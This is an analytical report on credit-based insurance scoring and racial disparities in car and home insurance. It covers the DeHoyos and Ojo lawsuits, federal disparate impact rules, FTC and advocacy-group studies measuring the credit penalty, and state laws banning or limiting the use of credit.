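The second step was easy for Allstate. Courts had accepted practices that were "significantly correlated" with a business goal, and Allstate took this to mean statistical significance. With millions of policies, even a very weak predictor can be statistically significant, so this reading would allow almost any variable an insurer put in a model. Scores would probably pass a stricter test too, because the differences in claims between score levels are large. To show that scores predict claims, Allstate gave the court the Texas insurance department's reports. The first report also contained the racial gaps in scores that the customers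 needed for the first step.

The third step is much harder for customers. Biery cited a Chicago case in which an employer conceded that its promotion test had a disparate impact and that an equally good alternative existed. The employer still won because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the alternative was available at the time or that the employer had rejected it. An insurance customer can hardly propose a better model without first seeing the one the company uses.

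Customers can see the model only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents and data. An insurer will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case first, and if the judge agrees, the insurer may never have to hand them over.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gave insurers an unusual ground for dismissal. Federal law normally overrides state law, but under the act courts may not read a federal law to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance, unless the federal law is specifically about insurance.

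The Supreme Court turned this into a test in 1999. A state insurance law blocks a federal claim if three conditions hold:

- the federal law does not specifically concern insurance;
- the state enacted its own law to regulate insurance;
- applying the federal law would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law.

The Fair Housing Act meets the first condition, and insurance codes meet the second. The scoring cases therefore depended on whether a disparate impact claim would impair a particular state law. An insurer has to do more than show that the state regulates prices. A federal appeals court wrote in a 1992 redlining case, "If Wisconsin wants to authorize redlining, it need only say so."

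### DeHoyos v. Allstate

Jose DeHoyos of San Antonio and five other customers sued Allstate in November 2001, about a year after the company introduced its scoring model. Insurance Journal reported that his premium rose 31 percent in a year (Wu and Birnbaum say 25 percent), although he and his wife had made one claim in 20 years. The six customers alleged that scoring led Allstate to charge Black and Hispanic customers more than similar white customers for car and home insurance.

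Allstate asked the trial court to dismiss the case under the McCarran-Ferguson Act and lost. In September 2003 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling, two to one. In *DeHoyos v. Allstate Corporation*, Benavides (2003) wrote for the majority that Allstate had identified no Texas or Florida law that the civil rights claims would impair. Both states had just passed laws on credit scoring, but those laws did not apply to earlier conduct. Allstate had also warned that the judge would become a "super actuary," overruling fifty state insurance departments. Benavides replied that courts decide whether practices are necessary in other businesses without running those businesses.

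Judge Jones, dissenting in *Dehoyos v. Allstate Corp*, thought that a disparate impact claim challenged the core of how insurers adjust prices for risk. She would have let the claims of intentional discrimination proceed, though she called them a diversion. In *DeHoyos v. Allstate Corporation*, a memo to members of the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, Sciacchetano and Binderup (2006) report that the association twice declined to file a brief supporting Allstate. The second time, it explained that it had already taken the position that the McCarran-Ferguson Act did not override federal civil rights laws.

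The Supreme Court refused to hear Allstate's appeal in April 2004, and settlement talks began that June. Allstate produced tens of thousands of documents, along with the data it had used to build its formula. The formula used about 30 of more than 300 variables compiled by the credit bureau TransUnion. The customers' experts analyzed the formula and policyholder data and identified variables they believed widened the racial gaps. Allstate then built a new model that left out or altered those variables, and the two sides agreed on it before the end of 2004.

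This was a real search for a less discriminatory alternative, and it took about half a year. The customers' lawyers and experts concluded that Allstate's new formula "materially" reduced the disparate impact, while the FTC reported in July 2007 that it had found no model that predicted as well with smaller gaps. But Biery's account of Allstate's formula leaves out the variables and any figures for the gap before and after or for the accuracy of either model. If the new model predicted claims as well as the old one, the experts had found what the third step requires. If it predicted worse, Allstate may have accepted a weaker model to end the lawsuit. Allstate was already revising its scoring when the talks began, so part of any improvement might have come anyway.

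Biery approved the settlement in February 2007. Allstate denied discriminating but agreed to use the new formula for two to three years and to let customers appeal if events such as illness or divorce had damaged their credit. It also agreed to pay for credit education and more advertising to minority customers. Class members could claim $50 to $150, depending on how much their scores improved under the new formula and how long they had held the policy.

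PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate Settles Credit Score Class Action* (2007) reported that the case affected about 4.8 million policyholders. That number appears to be 28 percent of Allstate's 17 million customers, based on an expert's figure for the share who were Black or Hispanic. If so, it includes people who got the lowest price because they had good credit. Few people seem to have filed claims. By early December 2006, about ten weeks before the deadline, the settlement website had logged 6,732 requests for its claim forms page. If each had led to one $150 payment, the total would have been about $1 million. The customers' lawyers received $11.72 million in fees and expenses.

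### What Allstate had to reveal

In the case, a manager at Allstate, one of the largest insurers, swore that the company did not know its customers' race and had never tested its formula for disparate impact. Biery concluded that without the lawsuit Allstate would not have identified the variables in question.

Allstate also confirmed that it had written a separate, nonproprietary version of its model for states that required disclosure. The FTC reported the same practice across the industry without naming companies. Biery noted that outsiders presumably had no way to check whether a model filed with a state was the one Allstate used for pricing.

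The settlement required Allstate to publish the new formula, but the old one, which had set the disputed prices, stayed secret, as did the experts' measurements. In October 2006 the NAIC's lawyers told its members that the association had been unable to obtain the discovery material because protective orders still restricted who could see it. The regulators who would have to approve the new formula could therefore read the settlement but not the evidence from the case.

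Biery gave weight to the fact that nobody had submitted evidence against the experts' conclusion. Ten individuals and groups had objected to the settlement, and some called the new formula worthless. But none could have tested it without the sealed data, so the lack of contrary evidence shows very little.

The final order also made a later challenge harder, though regulators were still free to act. Biery wrote in his opinion that claims arising from the new formula would survive the settlement, but the order bars class members from suing over Allstate's future use of that formula or any other with substantially the same variables and weights.

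### Ojo v. Farmers

According to a U.S. Justice Department brief, Farmers raised the home insurance premium of Patrick Ojo, a Black resident of Houston, by 9 percent in January 2004, though he had never made a claim. Ojo sued for himself and other minority customers. He alleged that Farmers used "undisclosed factors" in its scoring that had a disparate impact, not that it discriminated on purpose.

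The date of the increase hurt Ojo's case because Texas's 2003 law on credit scoring was in force by then. According to SCOTXblog's *Ninth Circuit certifies a question about Texas insurance law*, the trial judge read that law as approving scoring even if it had a disparate impact, and dismissed the case under the McCarran-Ferguson Act. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2009), a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed him, finding that he had misread Texas law and had treated Ojo's complaint about particular factors as an attack on scoring in general. A larger group of the court's judges then reheard the case and asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Texas law permitted a credit factor with a racially disparate impact.

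The Texas court answered in May 2011, holding in *Ojo v. Farmers Group, Inc.* that Texas bans scoring based on race but permits race-neutral scoring "even if it has a racially disparate impact." Ojo had argued that the Texas insurance code bans different prices "because of" race, the same words that federal courts had read in the Fair Housing Act to cover disparate impact. Justice Green, writing for the court, replied that the federal courts had also relied on that act's broad purpose of ending segregation. He found it more significant that the Texas labor code has a section on disparate impact and the insurance code does not.

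Green also used the state's own study, the best public measurement of the disparity in any state, against Ojo. Lawmakers had received the study before they reenacted the scoring rules in 2005 without relevant changes and let two bills to ban scoring die in committee. Green took this as evidence that the legislature knew about the disparity and chose not to let customers sue over it. Legislatures leave laws alone for many reasons, so the labor code comparison is probably the stronger argument.

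The answer effectively ended Ojo's federal claim, more than seven years after the increase. The courts had spent that time on whether he could sue. No court ruled on whether Farmers' scoring had a disparate impact, and the factors he complained about were still undisclosed.

Other states' laws could block similar suits. By the time of the DeHoyos settlement, Allstate counted 33 states with laws or rules authorizing insurance scoring, including Texas and Florida. The result in each state depends on how courts read its law. Rosenbluth (2017) reviewed insurance scoring cases and found that courts had interpreted the McCarran-Ferguson Act in conflicting ways.

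### Other cases

Nine Black customers in Louisiana brought a separate case against Allstate under state law in 2003, seeking damages that their lawyers valued at up to $3.5 billion. A federal appeals court held that they first had to take their complaint to the state commission that had approved Allstate's rates. The commission heard evidence in August 2005 and found the rates lawful. One statute the customers relied on covered only refusals to insure "solely because of the race" of the applicant, and credit reports do not record race. Biery thought their state claims were unlikely to succeed.

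Plaintiffs in a group of Tennessee cases accused Allstate of using credit reports without sending adverse action notices. The people who allegedly got no notice included adults who lived with an applicant and people who gave up after an initial quote. One expert in the case described the settlement notice as a "surrogate" for the missing notices, since it told people that their credit had counted against them. The case revealed a gap in disclosure but produced no measurements of scores or prices by race.

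### Litigation as a way to detect disparities

Customers can sue only if they know that credit raised their price. The DeHoyos class covered only people who had received an adverse action notice, and four months after Biery's order, the Supreme Court's decision in *Safeco v. Burr* limited who is owed one. Customers also need lawyers who can wait years for payment. In DeHoyos, the customers' lawyers spent over $580,000 on expenses, and their time was worth about $6.6 million at their usual rates. Even with that money, the customers might not have been able to sue as a group. Courts generally refuse to certify a class if some members gain from the practice that others challenge, and scores lower prices for many Black and Hispanic customers.

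DeHoyos took more than five years from filing to settlement approval, including more than two years of argument over whether to dismiss the case. The experts worked quickly once they had the data. For a few months in 2004, a small group outside Allstate could examine both its actual model and its customer data. Missouri's regulator never had a model to examine, and the FTC had to build its own.

A settlement ends the search for evidence as soon as both sides are satisfied. The customers' lawyers in DeHoyos wanted a better formula and payment for their clients, and they got both without publishing a measurement of the disparity. Other insurers and regulators couldn't learn which variables had widened it, except perhaps by comparing the published formula with a model they did not have. The case worked reasonably well as a way to change one company's formula, but it did much less to inform the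 public about the size of the disparity.

### Disparate impact law for insurers today

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The case concerned tax credits for affordable housing and did not settle how the theory applies to insurers that price by risk. In a 2024 opinion in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan*, Judge Pallmeyer, a federal judge in Illinois, called that a "longstanding and difficult question" that the courts had not resolved.

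In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a rule that set a single test for disparate impact claims in housing, and it refused to exempt insurers' risk-based decisions. Insurance trade groups sued. One of them, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, lost in the trial court and appealed, and an appeals court in Washington heard arguments in November 2024. Law360's *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD, et al* reports that on January 31, 2025, HUD asked the court to pause the case because the department's new leadership might reconsider the rule.

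The federal government has since turned against disparate impact liability in general. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which criticized the theory and directed agencies to move away from it. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its housing rule and leave the standards to the courts. HUD also revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

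The January proposal was still not final in August 2026, when HUD (2026) published a supplement that would also remove disparate impact from its rules for recipients of HUD funds. The supplement matters little to ordinary insurers, but HUD's reasoning is relevant to detecting harm. HUD objects that an organization may not know about an unintended disparity unless it investigates, so the threat of liability forces it to pay for an impact analysis and take race into account. Allstate had not investigated until customers sued. The threat of liability is also one of the few legal pressures on a company to test its own model.

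Rescinding the housing rule would not abolish disparate impact claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD does not argue that they are invalid. But the rule defines a discriminatory effect, sets out when a practice is justified and assigns the burden of proof at each step. Without it, judges would have to settle those points case by case. A home insurance customer could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, though in Texas the answer in *Ojo* would remain an obstacle whatever HUD decides.

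## Measuring what people pay: company records, price quotes and mortgage files

Neither the lawsuits against Allstate and Farmers nor the FTC's car insurance study had publicly measured how much credit scoring added to the premiums of Black and Hispanic customers. The FTC could try again with home insurance, and this time it planned to make insurers hand over their records.

### The FTC's home insurance study

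The Federal Trade Commission had expected to finish the home study by late spring 2008. But after Harbour and others objected to the voluntary car data, it turned to Section 6(b) orders to increase public confidence. In October 2007 it told Congress that the orders would delay the results until sometime between summer 2009 and winter 2010.

In May 2008 the Federal Trade Commission published a draft order for comment. It planned to send the order to nine companies that together had roughly 60 percent of the home insurance market. The companies would have to supply premiums, coverage, claims and credit information, along with rating manuals, underwriting guidelines, and records of applications and quotes. This information would have filled two of the largest gaps in the car study, which had no applications and few premiums that reflected scores.

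Insurers objected that the FTC's order would be expensive and that the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The American Insurance Association and National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (2008), whose members held about 70 percent of the market, calculated that the order would cover more than 40 million policies and 60 million people for each of at least four years. They expected companies to need six months to a year to retrieve the data they already had, at a cost of millions and possibly tens of millions of dollars. They also argued that Congress had not mentioned compulsory orders when it asked for the study, and that the FTC Act let the agency study insurance only at the request of a congressional commerce committee, and neither committee had made one.

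The second legal argument looks weak, since Congress had told the FTC to study insurance. The first is harder to dismiss, because the law did not specify how the agency should get its data. The complaint about size was reasonable, since the FTC could have improved on the car study's sample without collecting data on every policy at nine companies.

The FTC sent the orders in December 2008 anyway. According to Insurance Journal, the American Insurance Association complained that the agency was demanding data that insurers often did not collect. David Snyder, a vice president of the association, said consumers should be "very concerned" that companies would have to hand over details such as Social Security numbers.

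### What the FTC lost without names

The orders let an insurer send customers' personal details to an outside firm that the FTC had selected and that had to certify its data security. Some state laws might still have held the insurer responsible for those details, so in April 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (2009) also let insurers replace each customer's name, street address, Social Security number and date of birth with a unique number.

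This protected customers' privacy, but it removed the details the FTC had used in the car study to match customers to race records, surname lists and census blocks. Without them, the staff could at best have used the racial makeup of a larger area such as a ZIP code, which would have had the same uncertainty as Missouri's study. It would probably also have hidden part of any proxy effect, as identifying race by census block had done for cars.

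An insurer could have avoided the problem by sending names and unique numbers to an outside party, which would look up each person's race and give the FTC only the number and the race. The FTC did not say in its announcement whether anyone would do this. Without some such step, the staff also could not have checked the insurers' claims against an independent database, as they had for cars.

In March 2010 David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told a House subcommittee that the agency was still working on the home insurance report, then more than four years overdue. According to his written testimony, *Keeping Score on Credit Scores* (Federal Trade Commission, 2010), the report would use extensive data that the FTC had compelled the nine companies to provide. Leary (2010), an FTC economist, also listed the study as "underway" in slides for actuaries. No record of a published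 report has turned up.

### Prices for an invented homeowner

Researchers who cannot get insurers' records can still use quote tests to find out what the companies would charge. They invent a customer, get a price, change one characteristic and get another price. If only the credit score has changed, it must account for the whole difference. Real customers are harder to compare, mainly because they differ in many ways at once. A homeowner with poor credit may also have an older roof, for example.

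Quadrant Information Services, a data company, calculates the premium an insurer would charge for any combination of characteristics, mostly from the price schedules that insurers file with state regulators. The Consumer Federation of America and the Climate and Community Institute, two advocacy groups that want states to ban the use of credit in home insurance pricing, bought 608,105 of its quotes, dated August 2024. The quotes covered six of the largest home insurers in each state and every ZIP code. *Penalized* (Birss, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes them for the two groups.

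The invented homeowner had a house that would cost $350,000 to rebuild, and 157 characteristics stayed the same in every quote. The quotes used three credit levels, roughly equal to FICO scores of 820, 740 and 630. The researchers calculated the price difference between two levels within each company and ZIP code, then averaged the differences across companies, weighted by market share, and across ZIP codes, weighted by number of homeowners. Because they compared each company only with itself, a generally expensive insurer could not distort the result.

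An owner with low credit would pay $1,996 a year more than the same owner with high credit, an increase of 99 percent. With average credit, the owner would pay $792 more, or 39 percent. The increase for low credit was largest in Pennsylvania, at 181 percent, and was at least 100 percent in 23 states. It was only 24 percent in Florida, but premiums there are so high that this came to $1,182. California, Maryland and Massachusetts do not allow credit in home insurance pricing, and the difference there was zero.

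Birss and colleagues also compared how credit and natural disaster risk affect premiums. An owner with low credit in an area at the 1st percentile of disaster risk, among the safest, would pay $3,028, the same as an owner with high credit at the 71st percentile.

Angela Nelson, who directs Missouri's insurance department, doubted the study's dollar figures at a meeting of state regulators, according to *'Credit score penalty' doubling the cost of insurance for some, CFA reports* (Hilton, 2025). She pointed out that the study put the cost of low credit in Missouri at $2,403, while the state's average premium was only $2,050. Both numbers can be right, since the first is a difference between quotes for a particular house and the second is an average of what people pay for all kinds of houses. But the study's figures imply that even an owner with high credit would pay about $2,500 in Missouri,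 well above the average for everyone. Nelson also mentioned a St. Louis ZIP code where 73 percent of homes were uninsured and the average premium was $723. A quote for a $350,000 house is a poor guide to what people pay there.

The percentages are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because an expensive house raises both prices. The percentages still depend on how much insurers disclose. In Oklahoma, one company's filing omitted both the values of its credit-based index and their effect on the price.

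### Records of what homeowners paid

A mortgage servicer, the company that collects a borrower's monthly payments, often also collects money for insurance and pays the insurer. Its files therefore contain the premium, coverage limit and deductible, along with the borrower's credit score at the time of the loan. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used these files in *Pricing Protection* to measure what homeowners with different credit scores paid.

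The researchers, economists at the Federal Reserve and two universities, started with a database that covers about two-thirds of US home mortgages. They matched about 60 percent of the loans to property records by ZIP code, loan amount and closing date. The property records included an estimate of each house's average yearly losses from disasters such as windstorms and wildfires. The matched data had about 70 million records from 2015 to 2024, with one record per homeowner for each year they appear.

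They then divided borrowers into fifths by credit score and estimated a model of this form:

premium = effect of credit group + (b × expected disaster losses) + effects of coverage, deductible, year and location

The credit effect is the difference in premium between groups with different credit scores but otherwise identical terms. Over the whole period, owners in the lowest fifth of scores (below about 671) paid $336 a year more than those in the highest fifth (788 and above) for the same coverage and deductible in the same state. Disaster risk did not explain the gap, which rose to $354 after controlling for expected disaster losses. Comparing people within the same small census area lowered it only to $327. The gap grew over time, mostly because premiums rose, and reached about $550, or 24 percent, by 2024.

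Blonz and colleagues also compared successive owners of the same house, and found that an owner in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid $218 more for insurance than one in the highest fifth. If low-credit owners paid more only because their houses were worse, successive owners should have paid similar prices. Homes that sell may not be typical, and a house can deteriorate between owners, but most of the difference seems to be due to the owner rather than the building.

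### Why one study found 99 percent and the other 24

The two results differ by a factor of four, partly because the studies compared different groups. Birss and colleagues compared scores of about 630 and 820, while the lowest fifth in the mortgage data included people with scores up to 671. According to Blonz and colleagues, borrowers with a score of 620 paid more for insurance in 2024 than borrowers with a score of 800. The difference was about 0.4 percent of their mortgage balance per year, or $800 for someone who owes $200,000. This is more than $550 but far less than $1,996.

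Shopping around probably explains much of the rest. Suppose two insurers have equal market shares. Insurer A charges $2,000 to customers with high credit and $4,000 to those with low credit, while Insurer B charges $2,400 and $2,900. A quote test would show increases of 100 and 21 percent, which average about 60 percent. But if customers choose the cheaper company, those with high credit pay A $2,000 and those with low credit pay B $2,900, so the mortgage files would show a gap of only 45 percent from the same prices.

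The invented customers also don't negotiate or get a discount by moving their car insurance to the same company. Real customers who do either would bring average premiums below the quotes. Differences in coverage explain little of the gap, because average coverage was $331,000 in the mortgage data, close to the $350,000 in the quote test.

Blonz and colleagues also had no insurance scores. They used ordinary credit scores from when people took out their mortgages, so the scores might be years old. Errors in measuring credit usually make its effect look smaller, but the scores' age seems to have made little difference. Insurers often do not update credit information unless a customer asks, and when the researchers used current credit scores instead, the gap was $321, close to the original $354.

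For the consumer groups, Birss and colleagues argued instead that a regression cannot reproduce insurers' complicated formulas, while Quadrant follows them. This is a good reason to prefer quotes for measuring what one company charges for worse credit. Blonz and colleagues worked through a 97-step Allstate filing in Oklahoma and found that the price of the same policy rose 62 percent, from $5,775 to $9,334, across the four insurance scores they tried. The example covers one company in one state, but it makes large differences in quotes believable.

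However, a more accurate copy of the formulas would not show which companies people choose. The quotes are the better source for how an insurer treats poor credit, and the mortgage files are the better source for how much more low-credit owners pay. "Twice as much" fairly describes the typical quote but not the typical bill.

Both methods miss people who gave up on insurance. Lenders require borrowers to carry it, so the mortgage files leave out most owners who can choose to go without it. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that 14 percent of Hispanic homeowners and 11 percent of Black homeowners were uninsured in 2021, compared with 6 percent of white homeowners. If high prices caused some of this, neither the quotes nor the premiums would show it.

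### Washington's temporary ban

Even in the mortgage files, credit might not be what raises the price, because people with poor credit may have made more claims or shopped less carefully. Researchers could test this in Washington State, where the insurance commissioner stopped companies from using credit in June 2021 under an emergency rule that a court overturned that October.

Insurers could comply with the ban by replacing each customer's credit factor with a neutral one that kept the insurer's total premiums about the same. If credit factors caused the gap, low scorers' premiums should have fallen at their next renewal and high scorers' should have risen. If claims history or careless shopping caused it, the ban should have changed very little.

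Blonz and colleagues followed the same mortgages over time, so constant characteristics of a house or its owner did not affect the comparison. They subtracted the middle fifth's change in premium from each credit group's change. If a low scorer's premium rose by $25 and a middle scorer's by $200, for example, the estimated effect would be −$175. This removes increases that affected everybody, such as higher building costs. The comparison assumes that the groups' premiums would otherwise have moved together, as they did before June 2021.

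After the rule took effect, premiums fell by about $175 for the lowest fifth and rose by about $100 for the highest, relative to the middle. The gap began to return after the October ruling and was back at its earlier level by September 2022. In a separate comparison of policies that renewed each October, the ban removed about 70 percent of the gap between credit groups. Because the gap shrank and then returned, this is the best evidence that insurers' use of credit itself causes much of the difference in what homeowners pay. Owners did not noticeably change their coverage or deductibles, and the ban had no visible effect on missed mortgage payments.

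The researchers thought the result showed that insurers cannot easily replace credit with other factors. The ban was too short to settle that, because a company needs time to develop a new pricing model. The three states with long-standing bans provide better evidence. The gap between the lowest and highest fifths there was about $170, compared with $382 elsewhere. A permanent ban therefore appears to remove more than half of the gap but not all of it, perhaps because insurers can still use claims history and other traits that are associated with poor credit.

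Quotes from Washington do not fully fit this account. In August 2024, almost two years after the gap had returned in the mortgage files, Birss and colleagues found that low credit added only 9 percent to a quote there. Some insurers kept their neutral factors until the last court decision in 2022, and the companies in the quote data may have kept them longer, but neither study explains the difference.

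### Whether the higher price matches higher claims

The mortgage files contain no claims, so they cannot show whether low scorers also cost more to insure. Blonz and colleagues therefore used ZIP code averages that the US Treasury published for 2018 to 2022. Areas with lower average credit scores had more frequent but smaller claims, and their total losses were still higher relative to coverage. This supports the insurers' case for using credit, though it compares ZIP codes rather than individual people.

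The researchers suggested that owners with little savings file claims for damage that wealthier owners would pay for themselves. Wu and Birnbaum had suggested something similar after the Texas study. As further support, the researchers found that insurers charge low scorers more per dollar of expected disaster losses. In 2024, each extra dollar added about $1.10 to premiums for the lowest-scoring fifth and $0.90 for the highest-scoring fifth.

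That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Insurers usually multiply their factors together, so a credit factor that raises the whole premium by 24 percent also raises the part that covers disasters by 24 percent. This would turn $0.90 into about $1.12 even if the insurer made no assumption about who files claims.

The researchers could rule out some other explanations more convincingly. If poor maintenance caused the gap, the gap should be much smaller for newer houses. It was $305 for homes less than 15 years old, compared with $360 for all homes in the states that let insurers use credit. They also found no sign that insurers were charging for dubious claims, since the gap was no larger in states where companies spent more on contesting claims.

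### Quotes in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods

Neither the credit quotes nor the mortgage files include anyone's race. The Consumer Federation of America's next study, *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, July 2026), examined race by neighborhood. It used 216,151 quotes for almost 33,000 ZIP codes, from the same vendor and month as the credit quotes. The researchers held the owner's credit at the average level and changed only the location. They classified each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group, so an area where 45 percent of households were Black could count as Black if no other group was larger.

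The same policy cost an average of $3,184 in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. The researchers then adjusted for differences between the areas, one group of factors at a time.

| Adjusted for | Black ZIP codes, compared with white | Hispanic ZIP codes, compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +16% | +30% |
| State | +12% | +9% |
| State and disaster risk | +15% | +14% |
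| State, disaster risk, age and density of housing, frequency and size of claims | +10% | +11% |

Most of the gap for Hispanic areas came from their location in expensive states such as Florida and Texas. Gaps within individual states varied widely. In Michigan, prices in Black ZIP codes were 74 percent higher than in white ones, but in North Carolina they were 32 percent lower.

Cornelissen and colleagues concluded that the remaining gaps of 10 and 11 percent raise concerns about racial bias in pricing by neighborhood. The gaps are a good reason to investigate, but they are not evidence of overcharging on their own, because the adjustments were rough. The disaster loss figures average more than $430,000 per ZIP code, so they appear to be area totals, which grow with the amount of property and are a poor guide to the risk of one $350,000 house. Each year, 7.9 percent of policies in Black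 ZIP codes had a claim, compared with 5.5 percent in white ones. If the model captured that difference imperfectly, some of its effect would remain in the racial gap. However, Kabler's warning about adjusting for the effects of discrimination may also apply here, for example to the age of the housing.

The study also did not measure the effect of credit scores, because every invented customer had the same credit. Its figures are about pricing by territory, which had a larger proxy effect than credit for Hispanic customers in the FTC's car study. The researchers argued that the full racial gap is probably larger, since Black and Hispanic owners have lower scores on average and low scores raise prices. That is likely, but they did not measure it.

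### Combining race, credit and price

The table compares what each method measures. The first two rows describe what the FTC could have learned from the records it ordered, with and without names.

| Method | Race | Credit | Price | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC home study, with names | Each customer's, through matching | Each customer's score | Actual premiums | Each customer's claims |
| FTC home study, without names | At best the area's, unless someone adds it first | Each customer's score | Actual premiums | Each customer's claims |
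| Birss and colleagues | None | Three fixed levels | Quotes | Disaster risk by ZIP code |
| Blonz and colleagues | None | Score at the time of the mortgage | Actual premiums | Disaster risk by house, claims by ZIP code |
| Cornelissen and colleagues | Largest group in the ZIP code | Fixed at average | Quotes | Disaster risk and claims by ZIP code |

None of the three recent studies can show how much more Black or Hispanic homeowners pay because of their credit scores. That calculation requires the share of each group with low scores as well as how much a low score adds to the premium, and nobody has published those shares for today's home insurance customers. If 45 percent of one group and 20 percent of another had low credit, and everyone else paid the high-credit price, the $550 gap from the mortgage files would mean that the first group paid an average of $138 a year more than the second.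 The $1,996 gap from the quotes would raise that to $499.

Birss and colleagues want states to require insurers to disclose anonymous records of every transaction each year, including those with people who ask for a quote and don't get coverage. They model this on the federal law that has made mortgage lenders publish details of their loan applications since 1975. Their list of what insurers should report includes coverage, price, location, and the main characteristics of the customer and the home, but does not mention race. Unless insurers began to record race, researchers would have to match the records to other data or estimate it, as the FTC did, and anonymous records would make that as hard as it was in 2009.

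## Bans, limits and required testing

The yearly disclosure that Birss and colleagues want would go well beyond what most states ask of insurers. Most state rules on credit follow a model law from 2002, two years before Texas first matched scores to race. It was meant to protect individual customers from mistakes and harsh decisions. A few states went further and barred insurers from using credit to set prices. Since 2021, regulators have also begun to ask whether insurers' models treat racial groups differently.

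### The 2002 model law

NCOIL, a group of state lawmakers, adopted a model law on insurers' use of credit information in November 2002 for state legislatures to copy. Insurance Journal's *Will Model Credit Bill Score Victories Around the Country* (2003) reported that insurers and agents supported it and that 13 states had bills based on it within three months. A later article, *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (Insurance Journal, 2003), described it as an industry-backed middle course between a ban and almost no limits. The Federal Trade Commission reported that by June 2006, 48 states had acted on insurers' use of credit, and 27 had followed the model closely.

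The best-known rule in NCOIL's current *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) is that an insurer may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy solely because of credit. The act also bars insurers from basing renewal prices solely on credit. Both rules are easy to satisfy because insurers nearly always consider other factors too. In the earlier example, the insurer charged Ben $499 more than Ana for his credit, but the price would comply because the insurer also considered his driving record, car and neighborhood.

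Other rules give customers more practical help:

- The insurer must tell applicants that it may check their credit. If credit then counts against them, it must give up to four main reasons, though a credit bureau's standard explanations are enough.
- If a credit report turns out to be wrong, the insurer must recalculate the price within 30 days and refund any overpayment, for at most the past 12 months.
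- The insurer must update credit information at least every three years, with some exceptions, and usually once a year if the customer asks.
- Medical debts in collection, when marked as such, may not lower a score.

In 2009 NCOIL added exceptions to its model law for events such as a serious illness, a divorce or a parent's death. The customer has to ask for an exception in writing, and the insurer may require proof that the event directly affected the customer's credit. NCOIL readopted the model law in November 2025.

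### What the model law can reveal

None of these duties would show a regulator that Black customers have lower scores than white customers, because they deal with one customer at a time, as the federal adverse action notices do.

The model law also bars scores from using ethnic group, income or ZIP code. That rules out the crudest kind of discrimination, but it would not have changed the FTC's own scorecard, which used none of these inputs and still had wide racial gaps.

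The most useful requirement for detecting harm is that insurers file their scoring models with the state. With a filed model, a regulator could score a sample of people whose race it knew and compare the groups' scores. But the act provides no such sample, and it makes the filings trade secrets, so outsiders can't run the test either. Even in Texas, which makes filed models public, an outsider would have to find credit records linked to race.

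States could learn more about the effects of credit scoring with little effort. According to NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a state-by-state chart of the law, Arkansas has a form on which insurers report how many policies rose or fell in price because of credit. The form does not divide these counts by race, but it does measure the effect on prices, which the model law leaves out.

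### States that bar or limit credit

The table lists the strictest states and several with notable limits. It relies mainly on the NAIC chart, which the association last reviewed in June 2025. The chart omits California's ban on using credit in car insurance, which was already in force in 2003, and the California and Massachusetts bans on using it in home insurance.

| State | Car insurance | Home insurance |
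|---|---|---|
| California | Barred | Barred |
| Massachusetts | Barred | Barred |
| Hawaii | Barred in pricing | Allowed |
| Michigan | "Credit score" barred in pricing | Allowed in pricing, but not to refuse or cancel |
| Maryland | Allowed only to price new policies | Barred |
| Utah | Allowed to lower prices, or alongside other factors | Allowed |
| Idaho | Price with the worst credit may be at most twice the price with the best | Same |
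| Minnesota | May not be a reason to refuse or not renew | Same |
| Oregon | May not be a reason to cancel or not renew | Same |

Michigan's ban may be narrower than it looks. The car insurance law forbids insurers to use a "credit score," but another part of the insurance code lets them use "credit information" to set premiums if they disclose it. An insurer could argue that an insurance score falls under the second rule.

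Idaho has the kind of numerical cap that the Texas legislature asked for in 2003 and never got. If Ana had the best credit factor at their insurer and Ben had the worst, Ben's price would be 1.875 times Ana's, just inside the limit. The widest spread for bodily injury coverage in the Illinois price filings was 2.77 to 1, which would break Idaho's rule if the whole premium varied that much.

Recent changes have been modest. Since September 2025, Texas has required insurers that treat a customer worse because of credit to use information no more than 90 days old, and has let customers request a new calculation once a year. The model law already includes both provisions. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred credit bureaus from including medical debt in their reports. The Illinois secretary of state has been campaigning for a full ban.

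### Washington's temporary ban

Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried to ban credit scoring in insurance without waiting for the legislature. He wanted to protect policyholders whose finances the pandemic had damaged, and he relied on his general power to ensure that premiums are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. He also objected to credit scoring more broadly, calling it "unjust, secretive and unrealistic" in a statement from his office.

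The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report* (2021) describes a much narrower bill, which a legislative committee took up that February. It would require exceptions for people who had been through events like those in the NCOIL model.

Kreidler's emergency rule lasted only a few months before Judge Mary Sue Wilson struck it down on October 8, 2021, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Court overturns Washington's credit ban in insurance quoting* (2021). In February 2022, Kreidler adopted a longer rule, meant to last until three years after the pandemic emergency ended. Insurers sued again, and the court paused the rule before it took effect. Judge Indu Thomas overturned it on July 29, as La Corte (2022) reported in *Washington judge overturns insurance rate credit scoring ban*.

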